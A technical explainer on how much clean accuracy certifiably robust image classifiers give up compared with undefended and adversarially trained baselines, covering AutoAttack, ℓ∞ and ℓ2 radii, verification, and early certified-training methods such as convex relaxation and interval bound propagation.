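# How much clean accuracy certifiably robust image classifiers have given up since 2018

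## What is measured: clean accuracy, certified accuracy and radius

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the digits from 0 to 9 or a thousand kinds of object. A certifiably robust classifier is one for which, for many of the pictures it labels, there is a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size would alter the answer. These classifiers make more mistakes on unaltered pictures than classifiers trained without this guarantee, and much research since 2018 has tried to reduce the difference.

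### Adversarial perturbations and three kinds of model

People want such proofs because of adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image, computed to make a classifier give a wrong answer while a person still sees the same picture. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, defines a successful perturbation as one that belongs to an agreed set of allowed changes and after which the highest-scoring class is no longer the correct one. Researchers keep the allowed set small enough that the true label should stay the same, so any change from a right answer is a mistake.

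The comparison covers three kinds of model. An undefended model is trained in the ordinary way, only to predict the right label for each training image. Adversarial training adds an attack at every step, searching for a perturbation that makes the network do badly on the current image, then trains the network on the perturbed image. The usual search, projected gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that raises the network's loss (the penalty that training reduces) and moves it back whenever it leaves the allowed set.

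Certified training adjusts the network to lower a computed upper bound on the loss that any allowed perturbation could cause, rather than the loss from the worst perturbation an attack found. The true worst-case loss lies between these two values, because the attack may miss a worse perturbation and the bound may be too high, often by a lot.

### Three accuracies

Clean accuracy, often called standard or natural accuracy, is the share of unmodified test images that a model labels correctly. Test images are kept out of training.

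Robust accuracy, the counterpart to clean accuracy, is the share of test images that the model labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. In general, nobody can compute it exactly for networks of practical size. Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so every known exact method can become impractically slow as the network grows. Researchers therefore compute upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy.

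An attack that finds a successful perturbation proves that the image is not robust, but an attack can also miss a perturbation that exists. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into AutoAttack, the standard test. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step sizes. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, and the fourth uses random search without the network's gradients. An image counts as not robust if any of the four succeeds.

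The variety of attacks matters because a single attack may fail only because of poor settings. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. The accuracy of one defence on the digit dataset MNIST fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. AutoAttack accuracy is a much better upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy than the earlier figures, but a stronger attack could still lower it.

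Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which there is a proof that the label stays correct under every perturbation within the radius. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because an image without a proof counts against the model even if no perturbation within the radius would change its label.

Ten imaginary test images show how the three figures relate.

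| Test image | Correct when unmodified | Survives AutoAttack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 and 7 | yes | yes | no |
| 8 and 9 | yes | no | no |
| 10 | no | no | no |
| Accuracy | 90% | 70% | 50% |

The model misclassifies image 10 even when it is unperturbed. Because the allowed perturbations include no change at all, this image fails every test, so AutoAttack accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. AutoAttack found counterexamples for images 8 and 9, so no valid proof of robustness can exist for them, and certified accuracy can never exceed AutoAttack accuracy. Images 6 and 7 remain undecided. Each may be robust but beyond what the proof method can show, or may have an adversarial perturbation that all four attacks missed. The model's true robust accuracy could therefore be 50%, 60% or 70%.

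The undecided zone between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack varies widely from model to model. One MNIST network in Croce and Hein's evaluation, trained for provability, had 98.38% clean accuracy, 93.96% under AutoAttack and 93.32% certified, so its robust accuracy is known to within two thirds of a point. Adversarial training tends to leave a much wider zone. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, then used it as the teacher of a second network of the same design, trained for certification. The teacher reached 88.23% clean accuracy and 73.26% under AutoAttack, but verification software could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The student reached 81.55% and 70.71%, with 64.4% of the same 500 images certified. The student's clean accuracy was nearly seven points lower and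 its accuracy under attack less than three points lower, but far more of its robustness could be proved.

The ordering of the three accuracies holds only if all three are measured on the same images. De Palma's student model on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, has a certified accuracy of 32.6%, which is higher than its 32.30% accuracy under AutoAttack. This is possible because the first figure covers 500 images and the second covers the whole test set.

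Some proofs of robustness strictly apply only to an idealised version of the network. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, reports that some verification programs are unsound under floating-point arithmetic. Their proofs are based on exact real numbers, but computers round, and an adversary can exploit the difference.

### Datasets and radii

The radius, written ε, is the size of the largest perturbation allowed. Pixel values conventionally run from 0 to 1. Image files usually store 256 levels of brightness, so one step is 1/255, and most radii in this field are multiples of it. Two common measures of a perturbation's size are the ℓ∞ norm and the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

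| Dataset | Image size | Values per image | Classes | Training images | ℓ∞ radii | ℓ2 radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | 0.1, 0.3 | none standard |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 | 2/255, 8/255 | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 12,288 | 200 | 100,000 | 1/255 | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 |
| ImageNet, reduced | 64 × 64, colour | 12,288 | 1,000 | 1.28 million | 1/255 | none standard |
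| ImageNet | 224 × 224 after cropping, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 | 1.28 million | none standard | 36/255, 1 |

MNIST consists of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. *ASP* (2023), a paper on choosing small substitutes for large datasets, gives the usual number of evaluation images as 10,000 for CIFAR-10 (1,000 per class) and 50,000 for ImageNet.

Two of the datasets, downsampled ImageNet and TinyImageNet, are easy to confuse. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*, shrank every ImageNet image to 64 × 64 pixels so that experiments would need less computation, and kept all 1,000 classes. TinyImageNet has only 200 classes, with 500 training images each. A clean accuracy of 40% is a better result on downsampled ImageNet than on TinyImageNet because the classifier has to choose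 among five times as many classes.

The radii differ greatly in how much they let an image change. On MNIST, a radius of 0.3 lets every pixel change by up to 30% of the brightness range. A digit can remain recognizable after such a change because its pixels are mostly close to black or white. On CIFAR-10, 8/255 is about 3% of the range, and the 1/255 used on TinyImageNet is a single step on the 0–255 brightness scale.

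The radii in the table above also don't always match those at which researchers test adversarially trained models. The RobustBench leaderboards use ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and ℓ∞ 4/255 for ImageNet. Only ℓ∞ 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is also in the table, although researchers who certify by randomized smoothing, a statistical method explained below, report CIFAR-10 results at ℓ2 0.5 too. For the other radii in the table, a fair comparison with an adversarially trained model usually requires a separate experiment.

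A certificate at any of these radii covers only one image and one set of perturbations. It does not cover rotations, colour shifts or any other change that moves the pixel values further than ε. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

### Why ℓ∞ and ℓ2 results do not compare

An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is not necessarily more demanding than an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, because the two norms measure distance differently. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels × 3 color channels), so changing every value by 8/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 443/255, roughly 12 times the ℓ2 radius.

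Suppose that every one of the 3,072 values in an image moves by 8/255. The ℓ∞ size of this change is 8/255. Its ℓ2 length is

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74.

For a 32×32 colour image, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 permits changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, about twelve times the ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (0.14). An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 permits changes of length up to 0.43, slightly more than the largest of the three standard ℓ2 radii, 108/255 (0.42). An ℓ2 change of length 36/255 spread evenly over the image moves each value by only 0.65/255, less than one step of brightness.

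However, an attacker limited to an ℓ2 distance of 36/255 can put all of that change into one value, moving it four and a half times as far as the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows. Neither set contains the other, so a certified accuracy of 60% in one norm can't be ranked above or below 60% in the other.

The odd figure of 36/255 began as an attempt to make the norms match. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, wanted an ℓ2 set with about the same volume as the ℓ∞ set of radius 2/255, and converted by the approximate rule

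ε₂ = √(d/π) × ε∞,

where d is the number of values in the image. For MNIST, with d = 784 and ε∞ = 0.1, the rule gives the 1.58 that they used. They also checked that the closest two digits in the dataset lie at least 3.24 apart, about twice that distance. For CIFAR-10 they give 36/255. That figure fits d = 1,024, the number of pixels, whereas counting all three colour values of each pixel makes d = 3,072 and the radius about 62.5/255. Equal volume would not have made the two sets interchangeable anyway, but by the rule's own standard the radius that the field went on to adopt is little more than half the intended size.

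The same ℓ2 radius also allows a smaller change per value on a larger image, if the change is spread evenly. On a full-size ImageNet picture, which has 150,528 values, an ℓ2 change of length 1 moves each value by about 0.66/255. A radius of 36/255 allows almost the same change per value on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it allows less than a tenth of a brightness step (1/255).

### How a certificate comes about

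A network gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. If the margin stays above zero for every perturbation within the radius, the prediction cannot change. This is hard to prove because the radius contains infinitely many perturbed images, and there are three main ways to do it.

Most ℓ∞ results come from verification programs that compute a lower bound on the margin. The version that needs the least computation passes lower and upper limits for each unit through the network layer by layer. If the bound on the margin is positive, the image is certified. If it is negative, the bound may just be too loose, so the program then uses branch-and-bound.

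Li and colleagues describe the procedure for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The program picks one unit and splits the question into two cases, one where the unit's input is negative and one where it is zero or above. Within each case the unit is linear, so the bounds become tighter. The program then splits any unresolved cases again. Once every unit's case is fixed, the calculation is exact, so in principle the search always ends in a proof or a counterexample.

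The number of cases can double with each split, so researchers set a time limit. De Palma allows up to 600 seconds per image; Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, allow 1,000. Any image still unresolved at the limit counts as uncertified, so certified accuracy depends partly on the verifier and the time it is given. Li and colleagues estimate that such methods can handle networks of up to about 100,000 units if the networks were trained to be certifiable, and about 10,000 if they were not. This helps explain why the ℓ∞ benchmarks stop at 64 × 64 pixels.

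A second approach is to build the network so that its scores cannot change faster than its input, so a large enough margin on the original image proves that the prediction is robust. Checking these certificates takes almost no computation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) obtains them for networks of up to two billion parameters on full-size ImageNet.

Randomized smoothing, the third route, adds random noise to many copies of the image, has the network classify each one, and returns the majority answer. A larger majority certifies that answer against larger perturbations. Because the method estimates the majority from a sample, its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. The guarantee applies to the voting procedure, not to the network on its own. The second and third routes both work best with ℓ2 perturbations, as De Palma notes, so results that use different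 norms usually also use different types of certificate.

### The cost, and the share of a gap closed

The clean-accuracy cost of a certified model is a subtraction:

cost = clean accuracy of a named baseline − clean accuracy of the certified model,

in percentage points. If the baseline labels 95% of the test images correctly and the certified model 75%, the cost is 20 points. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, defines the same quantity with the sign reversed and applies it to 186 adversarially trained models.

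In Bunzel's results, the gap in clean accuracy depends on which undefended model is used for comparison. The 98 models for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 trail the best undefended model on record by an average of 12.01 points, and undefended models of the same or a closely related architecture by 7.59. The larger figure combines the accuracy lost to robustness with the advantage of a stronger design. The smaller one comes closer to isolating the effect of training, though about half of all Bunzel's matches are to a related architecture rather than the identical one.

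To follow the cost over time one more formula is useful:

share closed = (first gap − present gap) / first gap.

In a hypothetical example, the undefended baseline scores 95%, the first certified model 60% and a current one 75%. The gap has shrunk from 35 points to 20, so the share closed is 15/35, or 43%. If undefended models have since improved to 98% and the current gap is measured against that newer baseline, the gap is 23 points and the share closed drops to 34%. Both answers are legitimate, but a fixed baseline measures the progress of certified training, while a moving one measures whether certified models are catching up. The share is negative if the gap has widened.

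### Why clean accuracy needs certified accuracy beside it

Neither formula includes certified accuracy, so a model that has lost robustness can still score well on either. Bunzel therefore reports robust accuracy alongside the loss of clean accuracy instead of combining the two into one number.

Trading clean accuracy for certified accuracy, or the reverse, requires no new idea. A program that labels every picture "cat" has 10% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 10% certified accuracy at any radius. An ordinary undefended network gives up no clean accuracy but has almost no certified accuracy. Most methods have a setting that moves them between these extremes.

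In randomized smoothing, the amount of noise sets the trade-off between clean accuracy and certified radius, so a large gap in clean accuracy can reflect the noise level rather than progress over time. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Li and colleagues, 2019) tabulates the effect for the basic method on CIFAR-10. With noise of standard deviation 0.12, clean accuracy is 81%, and the method certifies 59% of images at ℓ2 radius 0.25 and none at 0.5. With noise of 1.00, clean accuracy falls to 47%, but the method certifies 34% of images at 0.5 and 10% at 2.0.

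Training on bounds has its own settings. The main one is the weight that the training loss gives to the provable worst case relative to the loss on clean or attacked images. At the lowest weight, several of the leading methods become plain adversarial training, which gives good clean accuracy but hardly any certificates. Kaulen and colleagues argue that a single published pair of accuracies therefore reflects the researchers' choice of settings as much as the method. They compare Pareto fronts instead, which are the sets of models for which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling.

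A smaller loss of clean accuracy is unambiguous progress only if certified accuracy, at the same radius and on the same test images, has not fallen. Which of two networks has the higher certified accuracy can depend on the radius. In Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, their own network, LipNeXt, has 85.0% clean accuracy, and an older one, AOL, has 71.6%. LipNeXt also has the higher certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 36/255, 73.2% to 64.0%, but AOL leads at 108/255, 49.0% to 43.3%.

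## The baselines: undefended and adversarially trained models

How much clean accuracy a certified model gives up depends as much on the baseline as on the model. On CIFAR-10, a reasonable baseline could be 99.50%, the best undefended accuracy on record, or about 78%, which a small network reaches after adversarial training at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. The choice between them changes any certified model's loss by about 21 points. Bunzel observes that work on adversarial training usually compares new models with earlier robust ones and omits an undefended model's accuracy.

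### Undefended models on the public leaderboards

Bunzel's VanillaBench supplies those missing scores for the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. It compares each model with several undefended references. The best accuracy on Papers with Code, a website that collects published results, shows the distance to the state of the art, and the median accuracy there represents a typical undefended model. The year-matched reference is the best result published up to the robust model's year. The architecture-matched reference is the accuracy of an undefended model with the same architecture, or with a related one if nobody has published that figure.

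| RobustBench track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Best undefended | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 99.50% | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 99.50% | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 96.08% | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 models) |
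| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 91.00% | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 models) |

The gaps are averages in percentage points. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but are divided into 100 classes, and adversarial training lowers clean accuracy far more there. On ImageNet, using the median undefended model as the baseline instead of the best one nearly halves the gap, because the 105 entries on that leaderboard range from 38.1% to 91.0% in accuracy.

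The exact matches give the most reliable estimate of how much clean accuracy a given network loses to adversarial training. The 41 such models on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 lose between 2.18 and 15.76 points. The proxies are less reliable. Many robust models use WideResNet-70-16, a residual network 70 layers deep and 16 times the basic width, and Bunzel compares them with the undefended accuracy of the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, 95.34%. An undefended WideResNet-70-16 would probably score higher, so this comparison probably understates the loss. It also explains why one robust model on the ℓ2 track appears to beat its undefended counterpart by 0.40 points. Among the exact matches on that track, every robust model is at least 0.84 points behind.

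Bunzel computes a second set of reference accuracies that excludes undefended models labeled in Papers with Code as trained on extra data. The best accuracy on every track stays the same after this filter. But the ImageNet record belongs to CoCa, which learns from pairs of images and text, so its training data must have gone beyond ImageNet. The filter evidently did not exclude such models, so 99.50% and 91.00% are best read as what undefended models achieve with any training data.

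The year-matched reference has a similar weakness. It gives 93.57% as the best CIFAR-10 accuracy up to 2018, although VanillaBench elsewhere lists 96.00% for WideResNet-28-10, a 2016 design. Hugging Face, which now hosts the leaderboards, has trimmed them, leaving only 20 to 22 CIFAR entries. The low 2018 figure barely affects the averages, because the record had already reached 99.37% in 2019 and most of the robust models came later. Several figure captions in VanillaBench also contradict its tables. According to one, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give an average of 87.49%.

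### The most robust models without certificates

The leading CIFAR-10 model at ℓ∞ 8/255 has 93.60% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Amini and colleagues built it by applying MeanSparse, which removes small deviations from the average in a trained network's features, to a WideResNet-94-16. Models using MeanSparse also lead on ImageNet at ℓ∞ 4/255, with 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% under AutoAttack, and on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 0.5, with 95.51% and 87.28%. Their clean accuracy trails that of the best undefended models by 5.90, 12.20 and 3.99 points, respectively. All three models date from 2024, and RobustBench listed nothing newer when Bunzel surveyed it in July 2026.

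Among models defended against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS comes closest to the undefended record for clean accuracy, trailing it by 4.27 points. It blends the outputs of a robust and a non-robust classifier.

On this leaderboard, more robust models tend to have higher clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at ℓ∞ 8/255 average 93.65% clean accuracy, six points above the average for the whole track. Larger networks and more training data probably raise both robustness and clean accuracy, so comparing two models of different sizes is a poor way to measure how much clean accuracy is lost to robustness itself.

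Adversarially trained models have also moved closer to undefended ones in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, their average clean accuracy rose from 87.14% for models published in 2018 to 91.42% for those published in 2024. Against a fixed baseline of 99.50%, the gap shrank from 12.4 points to 8.1, or by about 35%. On ImageNet, the average rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024, closing about 52% of the gap to 91.00%. These averages are not adjusted for differences in robustness between years, but they provide a rough rate of progress to compare with that of certified training.

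### How accurate an undefended CNN-7 would be

Most certified training for ℓ∞ uses CNN-7, a much smaller network than any of these leading models. It has seven convolutional and linear layers, with a ReLU after every layer except the last. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that shallow networks are preferred because the bounds a verifier passes through a network widen from layer to layer.

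A direct comparison would need the clean accuracy of a CNN-7 with only ordinary training. De Palma trained such networks on CIFAR-10 to test them as teachers, and so did Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Both papers report the students' accuracy but not the teachers'.

Another experiment by Melis and colleagues gives a usable substitute. They trained a CNN-7 to imitate the outputs of an adversarially trained CNN-7, using only unmodified images. The student reached 89.89% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly above its teacher's 88.67%, but only 30.72% under AutoAttack at 2/255. CNN-7 can therefore reach at least 89.89% clean accuracy, and ordinary training would probably do better, because a student trained by imitation also learns its teacher's mistakes. With a more robust but less accurate teacher, at 78.95% clean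 accuracy, the same procedure produced a student with 81.32%.

The missing figure for undefended models hardly matters on MNIST, because adversarially trained CNN-7s already label more than 99.4% of the digits correctly and an undefended one could add at most 0.6 points. It matters much more on TinyImageNet and downsampled ImageNet, which VanillaBench does not cover. The full-size ImageNet record cannot replace a figure for the downsampled version, since a 64 × 64 image has less than a tenth of the pixel values of a full-size one.

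### Adversarially trained CNN-7s

The baseline closest to a certified CNN-7 is a CNN-7 trained adversarially at the same radius. De Palma publishes such networks, as do Melis and colleagues, because both use them as teachers from which a certified network learns by distillation. De Palma trained the teachers against a ten-step projected gradient descent attack, with a penalty on the size of the weights, while Melis and colleagues mostly took ready-made networks from CTBench, a software library for certified training.

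| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Source | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Melis and colleagues | 99.47% | 98.97% | 0 of 10 images |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Melis and colleagues | 99.43% | 93.83% | 0 of 10 images |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | De Palma | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% of 500 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 88.67% | 72.41% | 0 of 10 images |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | De Palma | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% of 500 |
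| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 73.55% | 41.99% | 0 of 10 images |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | De Palma | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% of 500 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Melis and colleagues | 46.78% | 33.16% | 0 of 10 images |
| ImageNet 64 × 64, 1/255 | De Palma | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% of 500 |

The two sets of clean accuracies agree to within half a point on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. At 8/255 they differ by 4.6 points, though accuracy under attack is nearly equal.

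The certified column is less reliable than the other two. If the ten images were a random sample, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. The two TinyImageNet results therefore don't contradict each other, because with a true rate of 17.4%, ten random images would all fail about 15% of the time. De Palma's sample is much larger, but it consists of the first 500 images of each test set, which are clearly unrepresentative on downsampled ImageNet. The certified student that De Palma trained there has a certified accuracy of 5.6% on the first 500 images and 13.96% on all 50,000. On TinyImageNet the first 500 are easier than average, so the teacher's 17.4% is probably a little high.

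### Why verification fails on these networks

A network can resist every attack in AutoAttack on 73% of test images and still be almost impossible to certify, because a verifier works with bounds and adversarial training does nothing to keep them tight. For example, suppose that two units always carry the same value, which a perturbation can move anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and that a unit in the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero. Interval bound propagation, a layer-by-layer method that takes little compute, tracks each unit's lower and upper limits but not the fact that the units move together. It therefore calculates the new unit's limits as 0.4 − 0.6 and 0.6 − 0.4, which gives an interval from −0.2 to 0.2.

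For a whole linear layer, the half-widths of the intervals follow the rule

r_k = |W| r_{k−1},

where r_{k−1} and r_k list the half-widths before and after the layer, and |W| is the layer's table of weights with every minus sign removed. In the real network, positive and negative weights can cancel and keep the output steady. In the bound they always add up, and the excess multiplies from one layer to the next.

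Adversarial training computes its loss from single perturbed images, so it does not directly penalize wide interval bounds. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues computed the training loss of adversarially trained CNN-7s from their interval bounds and got roughly 100,000 to 1,000,000. A network that assigns equal probability to all ten classes would have a loss of 2.3. Trained with a ten-step attack at 8/255, their CNN-7 kept 40.14% accuracy under AutoAttack, but interval bounds certified none of the test images.

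Training with stronger attacks helped somewhat, but far too little to produce certificates. The loss computed from the bounds was lower with ten attack steps than with five, which De Palma and colleagues attribute to the network behaving more like a linear function near each image.

Modern verifiers start from tighter bounds than these and then use branch-and-bound, but wide intervals slow that search too. The search only has to split ReLUs whose input interval includes zero, and wider intervals leave more of them. Thirty such ReLUs can produce more than a billion cases, and a network of this kind may have thousands. The search then runs out of time, even with the 1,000 seconds per image that Melis and colleagues allowed.

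Poor verifier settings are an unlikely explanation. De Palma switched to looser starting bounds that were faster to compute for the TinyImageNet and downsampled ImageNet teachers, after finding that these worked better on adversarially trained networks. The verifier still certified none of the 500 images for the downsampled ImageNet teacher.

None of these failures shows that the networks are fragile. De Palma's teacher withstands AutoAttack at 8/255 on 41.62% of CIFAR-10 test images, and its robustness on those images is neither proven nor disproven.

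The TinyImageNet teacher is the exception, because verification software can partly certify it. The small radius must help, since narrower intervals at the input stay narrower throughout, but the downsampled ImageNet teacher has the same radius and no certificates. One difference in training is that the weight penalty was ten times stronger for the TinyImageNet teacher, which makes the entries in |W| smaller. This can only be part of the answer, because De Palma and colleagues found that a strong penalty of the same type on a deeper network tightened the bounds much less than methods that target the bounds directly. TinyImageNet also has 200 classes, compared with 1,000 in downsampled ImageNet, so there are fewer rival classes to rule out for each image.

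### Why these teachers may understate the cost

De Palma and Melis and colleagues wanted networks that would be good teachers, which are not necessarily the most accurate ones. De Palma trained several candidates with different weight penalties and training lengths, and kept whichever produced the best certified student. For CIFAR-10 and downsampled ImageNet, the chosen teachers trained for only 30 passes through the training data, while the certified students on CIFAR-10 trained for 160 or 260.

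Melis and colleagues show how much the choice can matter. They trained four CNN-7 teachers for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using two attack methods and two schedules. The attack methods were ordinary projected gradient descent and EDAC, which generates adversarial examples on which the network's predictions are less confident.

| Attack method and schedule | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 240 passes | 78.71% | 35.93% |
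| Projected gradient descent, 30 passes | 76.14% | 42.55% |
| EDAC, 240 passes | 78.95% | 42.48% |
| EDAC, 30 passes | 73.55% | 41.99% |

They chose the last of these for their main results because its student had the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. It is a poor baseline because the EDAC network with the long schedule has the same architecture, 5.4 points more clean accuracy and slightly more accuracy under attack. Measuring the clean accuracy lost to certification from 73.55% would therefore understate the loss by 5.4 points. De Palma's teacher, with 78.16% clean accuracy and 41.62% under attack, is within a point of the better network on both measures, so it is the safer reference at this radius.

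Even a well-chosen teacher has already given up some clean accuracy for robustness. The CNN-7 that Melis and colleagues trained without attacks reached 89.89% on CIFAR-10, 11.7 points more than De Palma's teacher at 8/255. Measuring the accuracy loss from that teacher captures the drop from tested to proved robustness but omits the earlier drop from adversarial training. At 2/255 the omitted drop is smaller, at least 1.7 points.

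CNN-7's small size also limits the baseline's accuracy. On TinyImageNet, De Palma tried a teacher with a larger architecture, PreActResNet18. It reached 50.90% clean accuracy, against 47.18% for the CNN-7 teacher, and 39.98% against 36.07% under a 40-step attack, after 30 passes through the data instead of 100. The difference is much larger on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the MeanSparse network at the top of RobustBench beats De Palma's teacher by 15.4 points of clean accuracy and 33.7 points under AutoAttack, partly because its architecture is far bigger.

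Comparing against a baseline of the same architecture is still the right way to isolate the accuracy lost to provability. For someone choosing a classifier to use, however, the accuracy lost by requiring a certificate is the gap between the certified model and the best large model they could have run instead. Without that requirement, they wouldn't be limited to a seven-layer network.

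## Training on provable bounds, and the results on MNIST

Certified training puts a verifier's bounds, which adversarial training ignores, into the loss itself. Ideally, it would minimize the worst loss that any allowed perturbation can cause,

max L(f(x + δ), y) over every δ with ℓ∞ size at most ε,

where f is the network, x an image and y its label. Because this maximum is out of reach, training lowers a provable upper bound on it instead.

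To get this bound, a method first computes a lower limit on the correct class's margin over each wrong class. It then uses these limits in place of the network's real scores in the usual cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between scores and rises as the margins shrink, so the result is never lower than the true worst-case loss. The early methods differ mainly in how they bound the margins.

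### The convex relaxation

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, start from the ReLU, the only part of the network that is not linear. Suppose that a unit's input a lies between ℓ and u, with ℓ negative and u positive. Its output z is max(0, a), a line with a bend at zero. Wong and Kolter replace the bent line with the triangle that encloses it:

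z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u(a − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

With ℓ = −1 and u = 1, an input of 0 gives an output of 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5. A unit whose input cannot change sign needs no triangle, because it is already linear.

After this replacement every constraint is linear, so a linear program can find the smallest possible margin. Solving one for each image and each wrong class at every training step would take too long. Wong and Kolter instead use the program's dual, a companion problem in which any solution that meets the constraints gives a valid bound on the original. They prove that the dual has almost the same form as the backward pass that computes gradients in ordinary training, so one such pass gives a guaranteed bound without a solver.

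The method must also compute the limits ℓ and u for every unit, layer by layer, which is the slow part. It takes a separate pass for each input value and for each ReLU whose input can change sign. A small MNIST network with two convolutional and two linear layers took about five hours to train on one graphics card, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

At radius 0.1, this network had 98.20% clean accuracy and 94.18% certified accuracy. The same architecture reached 98.93% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so training on provable bounds lowered clean accuracy by 0.73 points. A competing method of the time, which worked only for two-layer networks, had a certified accuracy of about 65%.

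Wong and colleagues used random projections to reduce the computation required in the same 2018 paper that introduced the ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Their best results at radius 0.1 were 98.92% clean accuracy and 96.33% certified accuracy. At 0.3 the method performed much worse, with 85.13% clean accuracy and 56.90% certified accuracy.

### Interval bound propagation

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, did without the linear program and trained on interval bound propagation (IBP), the same layer-by-layer limits that are so loose on adversarially trained networks. IBP starts from x − ε and x + ε for each pixel value. For a linear layer with weights W and offsets b, it takes the midpoint μ and half-width r of every incoming interval and computes

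μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W| r,

lower limit = μ′ − r′, upper limit = μ′ + r′,

where |W| is again W without its minus signs. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so IBP applies it to each limit separately:

new lower limit = max(0, lower limit), new upper limit = max(0, upper limit).

The whole calculation takes about as much work as two ordinary passes through the network.

Interval arithmetic can overestimate a network's output range because it ignores how units vary together. Suppose two inputs x1 and x2 can each vary by up to ε in either direction, and a layer computes y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range for each result, with width 4ε. If the next layer adds the two, x2 cancels and y1 + y2 = 2·x1, whose range also has width 4ε. Interval arithmetic instead adds the two widths and gives 8ε, twice the true value.

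A small change to the example shows how training against this slack reduces clean accuracy. If x2 has a weight a, so that y1 = x1 + a·x2 and y2 = x1 − a·x2, their sum is still 2·x1, with a true width of 4ε, but the interval has width 4(1 + a)ε. Lowering a from 1 to 0 removes all the slack, so training on the interval bound pushes a towards zero, even though x2 has no influence on this output. Another part of the network may use x2, for example through y1 − y2 = 2a·x2, and that signal shrinks with a. The network then has less information for telling unmodified images apart.

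Gowal and colleagues removed one source of slack by merging the last linear layer with the subtraction of one class's score from another's. In the example, multiplying out the two layers gives 2·x1. Earlier layers can't be merged this way because ReLUs separate them.

They also softened the loss, using

L = κ × clean loss + (1 − κ) × worst-case loss.

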